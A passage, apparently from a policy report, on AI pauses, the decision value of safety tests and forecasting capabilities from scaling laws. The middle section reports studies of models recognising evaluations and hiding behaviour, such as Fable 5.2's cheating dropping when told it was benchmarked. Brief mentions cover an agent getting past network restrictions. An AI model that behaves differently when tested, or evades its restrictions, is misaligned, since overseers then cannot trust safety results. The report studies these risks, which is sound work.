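The deadline allows every milestone to arrive up to 12 months late. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it that far takes about 5.8 halvings. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline leaves 30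 months, 18 for normal development plus 12 of delay. Both promises are therefore impossible if safety research is less than

17.2 / 30 = 0.57

times as productive as the fitted value. No rule for when to pause or how to divide the computing power can get round this limit, because the developer would run out of time to learn enough.

Gan then constructs a policy that comes close to the limit. The developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so the capability research that would have taken half of it without the delay takes only an eighth, and the other seven eighths go to safety.

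This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. It also reduces the value customers receive from services over five years by 13 percent, and they receive nothing in the first two years. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any policy keeps both promises.

The promises would cause a smaller loss if the regulator knew more about the productivity of safety research. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, the developer could spend 7.5 months on learning instead of 12 and serve customers during the development that follows. The five-year loss would then be only 4.1 percent, but the risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent, compared with 2 percent under the 12-month policy.

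All of these figures follow from assumed inputs, and none is a measurement or forecast of what a pause would achieve. The model also assumes that the developer obeys the rule, that its computing power keeps growing whatever the rule requires, and that the danger ends when the final model is complete. The productivity limits are the same for full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The ceiling alone would still allow a high total risk, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The simulated risks are much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

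### Whether to pause early or late

Gan's main results favour an early pause, while Bostrom recommends a late one. In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with capability researchers' computing power moved to safety, reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start reduces it further. Safety knowledge gained early helps protect every later model, and waiting at the start adds little risk because the first model is not very dangerous.

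Delaying the pause helps noticeably only when two assumptions change together. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause is still best. If half of what researchers learn stops applying as models improve, the best time to start is just over two months in, but waiting until then adds almost no benefit. If both are true, the best time to start is after about nine months, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

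So the disagreement depends on how well lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones and on how much the stronger models help. Even in the case most favourable to waiting, starting the pause at once loses only about three points, while starting it too late can lose much more. In the basic scenario, with safety research at its usual share, a short pause after month 15.9 increases the danger, because the model is already hazardous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

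A ceiling can still force a later pause. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and both changed assumptions, both promises can be kept only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Lessons from an earlier pause would have faded too much to protect the final models.

### Does time buy safety?

According to Gan, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Amodei argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. That is plausible, but a regulator cannot infer from it whether the true figure is above 0.57.

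The fitted value is fairly optimistic. Removing 8.3 percent of the hazard each month compounds to about 64 percent in a year, which falls between the 50 and 90 percent rows of Bostrom's first table. At that rate, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would remove about 11 percent of later hazard, or about 23 percent if the computing power for capability research also went to safety. Someone who expected safety work to remove 10 percent of the hazard a year would expect a six-week delay to remove about 1 percent.

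There is little practical evidence on how long a pause should last, and OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 provide some of it. The September repairs show that known faults can be fixed in a pause of less than two weeks. But a list of repairs doesn't show how many faults remain, or how much each repair lowered the chance of a catastrophe. The people who approved the August controls had thought they were good enough, but an agent got past its network restrictions within weeks.

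A developer may also spend a pause on work that does little for safety. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, so a regulator could struggle to tell which a company was doing. It proposes making companies publish the work they count as safety research. Competitors could then copy the results, so a company would gain little from using the pause to make stronger models. But the company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make those experiments less useful.

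### When a pause adds danger

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make a catastrophe more likely, because the developer spends longer with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Restricting AI research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when time spent with those dangerous models is riskiest.

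In the same scenario, a complete pause near the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later moves through the most dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. This depends on the assumption that taking a step quickly makes it no more dangerous.

Many people who worry about pauses think the opposite. They fear a compute overhang, in which chips and better methods accumulate during a pause and then allow a sudden jump in capability. The AI Futures Project warns that this could happen if an international agreement breaks down. If rapid steps are much more dangerous than slow ones, the overhang could cancel the benefit of the pause. A developer could reduce the danger by resuming more slowly, but would then lose the advantage Gan finds in catching up quickly.

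A pause that only some developers observe can move the work to less careful developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the risk of a global catastrophe at 6.7 percent if both sides keep to a two-year pause. If the leader pauses alone and uses the time for safety research, the estimated risk is 29 percent, and the other side takes the lead after about a year.

Bostrom lists several political dangers of a pause. One that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. An exemption for national security could shift development towards the military, with more secrecy and emphasis on weapons. A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. If the people in charge are healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work, their successors may make the same choice when those decades are over. If the condition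 for ending the pause were written down before it started, they would at least have to explain why they had changed it.

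## What is a safety test worth before a decision?

A pause can make a model safer, and it also gives the company time to find out how dangerous the model already is. That knowledge can be worth waiting for even if nobody improves the model. The value of information is how much evidence raises the expected payoff by changing the decision. Evidence that would not change the decision is worth nothing at that gate.

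In the worked example, a successful release is worth 100, a catastrophe costs 2,000, and the release risk is 2 percent. Suppose the 2 percent is an average. There is an 80 percent chance that the model is fairly safe, with a risk of 0.5 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, with a risk of 8 percent. Releasing the safe model is worth

0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 2,000 = 89.5,

and releasing the dangerous one is worth

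0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 2,000 = −68.

A company that can't tell whether its model is safe should release it, for an expected value of 58. If it could find out, it would release the model only if it were safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 89.5 = 71.6. The difference of 13.6 is the value of perfect information. No test of this model can be worth more than that, so the company should not pay 15 even for a flawless one.

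### An imperfect test

A real test makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. The chance of a flag is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged model is dangerous, which is the share of all flags that come from dangerous models: 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 percent. The release risk after a flag is about 5.7 percent. This is above the break-even risk of 4.8 percent, so the company should cancel. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7 percent, and the company should release. The plan is worth

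0.72 × 89.5 − 0.02 × 68 = 63.08,

where 0.72 is the chance that the model is safe and passes, and 0.02 the chance that it is dangerous and passes. The test is therefore worth 5.08, and the company should run it if it costs less than that, including the cost of the delay.

| Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous | Release risk after a flag | Value of the test |
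|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 8.0% | 13.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 5.08 |
| 90% | 20% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 12.2% | 4.7% | 0 |
| 50% | 1% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 6.08 |

If the test flags 20 percent of safe models, or only 50 percent of dangerous ones, the risk after a flag stays below break-even. The company should then release the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. In general, with a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the test is worth

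13.6 × d − 71.6 × f,

or nothing if this is negative. A flag has to be at least 5.3 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one before it should change the decision. The last row may be surprising. A test that misses half of the dangerous models is worth more than one that misses a tenth, because it hardly ever makes the company cancel a safe model.

The value of a test also depends on what the company can do with a flagged model. Suppose it can pause, as before, which gives up a tenth of the benefit and removes half the risk. Pausing every model is worth 69.1 without any test. With the original test, the company should release the models that pass and pause the flagged ones, which is worth about 71.0. The test adds only 1.9 now, because the company already has a good way to handle a model it is unsure about. But the version with 20 percent false alarms, which was worthless when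 the only response was to cancel, is now worth about 1.5, because a weak warning can justify a delay even when it can't justify giving up the model.

### Models that recognise tests

These calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which is becoming less safe to assume. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores are closer to an upper limit on how well models detect tests than to how well they do so unprompted,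 and even that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

A model's recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they might be in a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test, so part of the apparent success of training against scheming may come from models recognising the test.

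Some of the newest models seem to react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a line to the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

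The worked example gives a rough idea of how such a change could affect a safety test. If dangerous models hid their behaviour in the same proportion as Fable 5.1 did, the detection rate would fall from 90 to 84 percent and the test would still be worth 4.2. If they hid it in the same proportion as Fable 5.2, the detection rate would fall to about 19 percent, and a pass would lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20 to 18 percent. The test becomes worthless once more than about 42 percent of the dangerous models it would have caught recognise the test and hide their behaviour.

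Models can also look worse in a test than they are. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 23 percent of real ones. Their behavior in the test seemed to depend a lot on what they took its purpose to be. They respected the warnings 61 percent of the time when they identified the purpose correctly, but only 23 percent when they mistook it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warnings as an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

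A model that hides bad behaviour lowers the detection rate, and a harmless model that misbehaves because it misreads the test raises the false alarm rate. Either change can make the test worthless. In the worked example, the original test loses all its value if the false alarm rate rises from 10 percent to just over 17 percent.

### Measuring the problem

It is hard to say how often models suspect they are being tested, partly because they don't always write it down. Anthropic called the rate for Claude Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic found signs of suspicion in the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in about 29 percent of the company's main behavioural tests.

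The rates differ greatly between tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models voiced suspicion less than 5 percent of the time in every condition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring the problem in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. One low rate therefore doesn't show that a developer's tests are sound. The developer would have to measure suspicion in the particular test that supports the decision.

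A simple way to check whether a model already treats a prompt as a test is to add a note saying that it is one and see whether the answers change. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this in a study of whether models' own values bias their answers, and the note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. The paper took this as a sign that the models had not already been treating the original prompts as a test, since otherwise the note would have added no information. This supports the original result, but it also suggests that a later version of the test would understate the bias if the models recognised it.

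Some testers have stopped relying on results they can't interpret. Anthropic withheld full results from a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often written that it suspected a test, and the company did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator has also declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Declining was probably right, because overrating a test makes a model that passes look safer than it is. If a company believes a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models when it catches only 50 percent, it will think a model that passed has a 2.7 percent chance of being dangerous, when the true figure is 12.2 percent.

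More realistic tests should help. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, but says it will also keep using other arguments for safety, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI has found that models can recognize even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to directly suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved as it did with real users. But a developer testing a new model would not know in advance how its behavior differs in tests, as these researchers did.

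### How much a pass should count

A pass raises the odds that the model is safe, and the size of the increase depends on how often dangerous models also pass. Before the test, the odds that the model is safe are 4 to 1. A safe model passes 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one 10 percent, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9, to 36 to 1. If dangerous models recognize the test and the detection rate falls to 50 percent, they pass half the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

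Running more tests helps less when a model that fools one is likely to fool the others. Two independent passes would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 81, leaving a 0.3 percent chance that it is dangerous. But if a model that fools the first test always fools the second, the second pass adds nothing and the chance stays at 2.7 percent. Ten tests that a model can recognize by the same features may be worth little more than one.

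Passing a safety test is also evidence only against the danger it tests for. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes Google DeepMind's premise that an AI model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Its counterexample is the trading firm Knight Capital, which deployed faulty code in 2012 and, without anyone hiding anything, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. If half the dangerous models in the worked example were dangerous in ways that didn't involve stealth, a stealth test that caught 90 percent of the others would catch only 45 percent of all the dangerous models. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the test would be worth nothing in deciding whether to cancel.

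Accidents are also evidence, and a model has less reason to suspect that they are staged. After the 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity testing, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Raising it makes sense, but "very low" and "low" are no more precise than OpenAI's "cannot rule out".

### Bostrom's model of repeated tests

A company that can test a model several times needs a plan for what to do after each possible series of results. Bostrom adds such tests to his model of how long to pause before launching superintelligence. The planner doesn't know the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the risk over time, and a new test takes place each time it has fallen by another fifth. The system's probability of failing each test equals its risk at that moment.

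Suppose the system is ready now. By the time of the first test, the seven possible risks have fallen by a fifth, and their average is 40 percent. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each possible risk by the chance that a system with that risk would produce the test result. A pass lowers the average risk to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Bostrom notes that such tests can rarely distinguish a risk of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, though they are better at spotting a terrible system.

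This kind of problem is a partially observed Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions in which the true state is hidden. The planner acts on the date and on a belief, meaning the current probability of each of the seven risk levels. Bostrom solves it by backward induction, comparing "launch" with "wait" about every 18 days. The solution is a policy that gives the best action for each date and belief, instead of a fixed launch date. (A speed limit that adjusts to evidence applies the same idea to development as a whole.)

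When the system is ready now and safety work later slows to removing 5 percent of the risk each year, a planner without tests should wait 3.9 years whatever the true risk. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if the risk started at 1 percent, 4.9 years if it started at 50 percent, and 8.9 years if it started at 99 percent. The next table gives Bostrom's averages over all seven starting risks. In the table, "slower-phase progress" is the share of risk that safety work removes each year before the system is ready and after the early burst of progress ends.

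| Time until the system is ready | Slower-phase progress | Average wait without tests | With tests | Launch risk without tests | With tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| None | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
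| 10 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.3 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing doesn't always make the launch safer. In the second row, it cuts the average wait by two years and slightly raises the average risk, but the planner still gains because fewer people die while waiting for a system that was probably safe. Tests are worth least when the system is 20 years away, since by then safety work has made the risk low enough that almost any result leads to a quick launch. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive, and adds that real tests could also help researchers find what to fix.

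The model does not account for systems that recognise tests. It assumes that each result depends only on the true risk and provides independent evidence. Suppose instead that systems with a starting risk of 80 percent or more always pass, because they are capable enough to spot the test. A pass at the first test would then raise the average risk slightly, to about 41 percent. Launching after good results would favour the high-risk systems that the policy was meant to hold back.

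### Waiting to learn before an irreversible step

Evidence can also arrive without a test if the company waits. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Waiting keeps both options open, so the eventual decision can use whatever is learned in the meantime. They showed that this is a reason to demand a larger expected benefit from an irreversible project, even for someone who is not risk-averse.

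Suppose that waiting reveals whether the model in the worked example is safe or dangerous, but does nothing to improve it, and that the delay cuts the benefit to 90. Waiting is worth

0.8 × (0.995 × 90 − 0.005 × 2,000) = 63.6,

which beats the 58 from releasing now. If the risk were known to be exactly 2 percent, there would be nothing to learn, and waiting would be worth only 48.2. Immediate release is worth 58 in both cases. So more uncertainty about the risk, with the same average, makes waiting better without making release worse. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* proves a similar result for businesses deciding when to adopt AI. Its author, a venture investor, adds the option of a limited trial, which beats waiting exactly when what the business learns is worth more than the trial costs.

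*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to whole economies. In its model, a new technology raises productivity but might cause a disaster, after which some industries can't go back to the old technology. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best plan is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can call for slower adoption, because committing too soon risks a larger loss. Companies that don't pay for all the damage adopt the technology too quickly.

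In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans replies that the case for delay depends on how society learns about harms. If some harms become visible only when people use AI, society learns nothing about them by waiting, and faster adoption can reveal them sooner. His argument is stronger when adoption is reversible.

Suppose the company can learn whether the model is dangerous only through its use, and finds out after a period that carries a tenth of the total benefit and a tenth of the total risk. If it then withdraws a dangerous model, releasing now is worth about 70.4. Waiting, which teaches it nothing in this case, is worth 48.2. On these numbers Gans is right, but this holds only if the company can actually withdraw the model and the danger first appears in a smaller form. Those conditions are plausible for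 misleading answers or fraud, but much less so for stolen weights, an open-weight release, or a model that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. A limited release is a reasonable compromise for harms that grow with the number of users, because the company can learn from use while exposing fewer people.

### Which questions are worth answering

Before gathering evidence, a company or regulator has to choose what to look for. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) ranked possible signs of AI danger by how informative they would be. The Forecasting Research Institute team interviewed 21 experts and 3 skilled general forecasters about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate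 of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

The ranking counts both the size of the change and the chance of seeing it. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent. An event with a 10 percent chance would raise this to 5 percent if it happened, and its absence would lower it to about 0.56 percent. The average change, up or down, is 0.8 percentage points. An event that would raise the estimate to 50 percent but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening gives an average change of about 0.1 points, so the first event is the better one to watch for.

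The most informative question, which scored 6.34 percent of the maximum possible, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response. The second, at 3.55 percent, was whether AI systems would take away important rights or freedoms from a sizeable part of a country's population by 2030, for example by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting. A question about revenue from deep learning came third, at 1.68 percent. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored only 0.28 percent. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

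The sample was small, and the forecasters had to make quick judgements about unlikely and distant events. They were also fairly sceptical of AI risk. The experts, who were more worried, put more weight on whether developers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. People who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which test to pay for.

A high score also doesn't make a question useful for a go/no-go decision. These scores measure changes in a forecast, but a company needs evidence that could move its risk estimate across the break-even level, and it needs that evidence before it acts. Forecasters would learn a great deal from large-scale deaths, but too late to inform the decision to release the model that caused them. Revenue is far less informative, but anyone can observe it without waiting for a disaster.

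## How well can the results of a training run be predicted?

Two probabilities matter when deciding whether to start a training run: the chance that the model will be capable enough to be worth finishing, and the chance that it will be so capable that it crosses a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards. In the worked example, the first probability was 70 percent, and training is worthwhile as long as it is above about 32 percent, so even a large error in that estimate may not change the decision. An error in the second probability can leave a company training a dangerous model without the protections it needs.

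Both probabilities come from a forecast of how strong the model will be. Developers usually predict the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and then estimate what a model with that loss will be able to do. The loss prediction is much more reliable than the estimate of abilities.

### Predicting the loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and roughly 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37 percent and 47 percent for the right token.

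Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers use more computing power. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the forecast as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where C is the computing power used in the run, L∞ is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, A is the excess over the floor when C is 1, and α determines how quickly the excess shrinks.

Suppose a company trains three small models with 0.01, 0.1 and 1 units of computing power, and their losses are 1.29, 1.13 and 1.00. A curve with a floor of 0.50, an A of 0.50 and an α of 0.10 fits these results. A full run with 100 units should then reach a loss of

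0.50 + 0.50 × 100^(−0.10) = 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.631 = 0.815.

Other curves fit almost as well. The forecast becomes 0.83 if α is 0.09 and 0.80 if α is 0.11. The floor is harder to estimate because none of the small runs gets close to it. A curve with a floor of 0.30 and one with a floor of 0.60 can both match the three small runs to within 0.4 percent, but the first forecasts a loss of 0.79 and the second a loss of 0.83. After allowing for ordinary variation between runs, the company might choose a standard deviation of 0.02 for the forecast, which gives a 90 percent interval of 0.78 to 0.85. The chance of reaching a loss of 0.83 or lower is then about 77 percent. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the chance would be 65 percent.

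Real forecasts vary a lot in accuracy. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted a curve to small models of particle physics data, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times as much computing power. The curve's predictions for the larger models were off by at most 0.66 percent. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected results from 485 language models from many developers and found that the best forecasts were typically off by about 4 percent. Training the same model again from a different random start can change the loss by almost as much. When they took part of the curve from other models to predict the loss of the largest version of OPT, which has 175 billion parameters, the error was 15 percent starting from a version with 30 billion parameters and 37 percent starting from one with 8.7 billion.

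Careless small runs are one cause of bad forecasts. Small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as the size of each update to the weights. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could not fit a reliable curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. The curve was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256.

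### From loss to ability

A developer has to estimate from the abilities of earlier models whether a new model with a loss of 0.815 can repair a large program or break into one, because the loss alone doesn't show this. Suppose the developer's earlier models gained 2 percentage points on a programming test for every 0.01 drop in loss, and a model with a loss of 0.90 scored 40 percent. The new model should then score 57 percent.

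Performance on many tasks doesn't improve predictably as a model's loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, or stayed flat and then jumped. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

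A curve can fit early results closely and still forecast later ones badly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used early checkpoints of one model to forecast its scores on ten tests after about 18 times as much training. Forecasts based on loss were off by 5.9 percentage points on average, and by 0.1 to 13.1 points on individual tests. On one test, the curve fit the early results closely but overshot the later score by 9 points. The average error fell to 2.4 points when the researchers instead based forecasts on how well the model predicted the steps of worked solutions to the problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar improvement from a neural network trained to make the forecasts. The network's average error was 2 points over 66 tasks, 44 percent less than that of a standard method.

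These better methods narrow the gap, but they have mostly been tried on tests where weak models already get some questions right. The abilities that capability thresholds are meant to catch are harder to forecast. If every small model fails at a difficult cyberattack, there is no trend in their scores to extrapolate.

Post-training also changes what a model can do without changing the base model's loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but is not affected by reinforcement learning. In his figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked it above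 o3, but it scores only 137.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with public weights, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If leading companies' models behave similarly, a forecast based only on pretraining would miss about half the progress.

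One way around the problem is to forecast the finished model's score directly from computing power. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of finished models exceed at each level of pretraining computing power. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the boundary. A company watching for a dangerous ability should worry most about underestimates like this.

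### Disappointments in 2024 and surprises in 2026

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes press reports from late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with the results of their latest large training runs. OpenAI's Orion improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic removed the promised release date for Claude 3.5 Opus from its website. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed that Opus had failed, saying that it had scaled as expected and that Anthropic was using it to train a smaller model. Understanding AI replied that both accounts could be true, since Anthropic would have released a dramatically better model even at a high price.

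OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5. Its low loss suggests that pretraining had worked, and that the model disappointed because the lower loss didn't make it useful enough to users. A run can reach its target loss and still produce a model that isn't worth selling, so a company should define success at the first gate by what the model can do.

The disappointments also worried lawmakers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most regulation of frontier AI assumed new abilities came mainly from larger pretraining runs. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

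Progress in pretraining then sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models, partly to support a proposal for loss-based limits on development. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a fall of 0.1 takes less than eight months instead of four and a half years.

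OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, similarly attributes it to two years of research results and a delayed increase in scale arriving together. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions doubts about the measurement, including a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could not have produced the steep fall in 2026, though it could make the earlier progress look slower than it was.

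Scores on tests of ability also rose faster than expected. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, on which the record had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the record would have risen from 158.6 in March 2026 to about 168 in early November, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Scores rose even more sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

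The industry record can improve faster even if some companies aren't accelerating. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, at a different time. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the type of test. Epoch AI found no acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on one of four measures, a set of programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

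These breaks are mainly failures of forecasts based on date. A company that knows its own methods and computing budget may have predicted the loss of each 2026 model quite well. A regulator without that information could only extend the old trend line, so it needs a wider forecast range than the company does. But predicting the loss was not enough to predict what the models could do. OpenAI says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

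### Checking the forecast during the run

A developer can correct its forecast while the model is training. It saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during the run, and compares their loss with the predicted curve. If something goes wrong, it can return to an earlier checkpoint or end the run early. Choshen and colleagues found that developers can generally estimate the final loss once a run is about a third complete, provided they ignore the losses from roughly the first tenth of the run.

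This turns one large decision into several smaller ones. In the worked example, training costs 10. Suppose a more ambitious run has only a 30 percent chance of success instead of 70 percent. Committing to the whole run is worth

−10 + 0.30 × 37.2 − 2 = −0.84,

so the company should not start. Now suppose it can tell after a third of the run whether the model will fail. It then saves the remaining cost of 6.7 in 70 percent of cases, which makes starting worth about 3.8. Even if it recognises only half of the failing runs, starting is worth about 1.5.

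Checkpoints are less informative about danger. A checkpoint from pretraining has not been through reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues found that base models score well below the best finished models on mathematics and on following instructions. A checkpoint can therefore look harmless before later training brings out what it can do. To get a useful result, the developer has to give a copy of the checkpoint some of that training before testing it.

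Developers must also choose how often to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. If the curve in the example also describes progress within a run, the last fourfold increase lowers the loss from 0.862 to 0.815 and raises the programming score by about 9 points. A company that must not exceed 70 percent without stronger safeguards would therefore have to act once a model scored above about 61 percent. If it tested at every doubling, the score would rise by only 4 to 5 points between the last two tests, and the company could wait until about 65 percent.

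### How wide should the forecast be?

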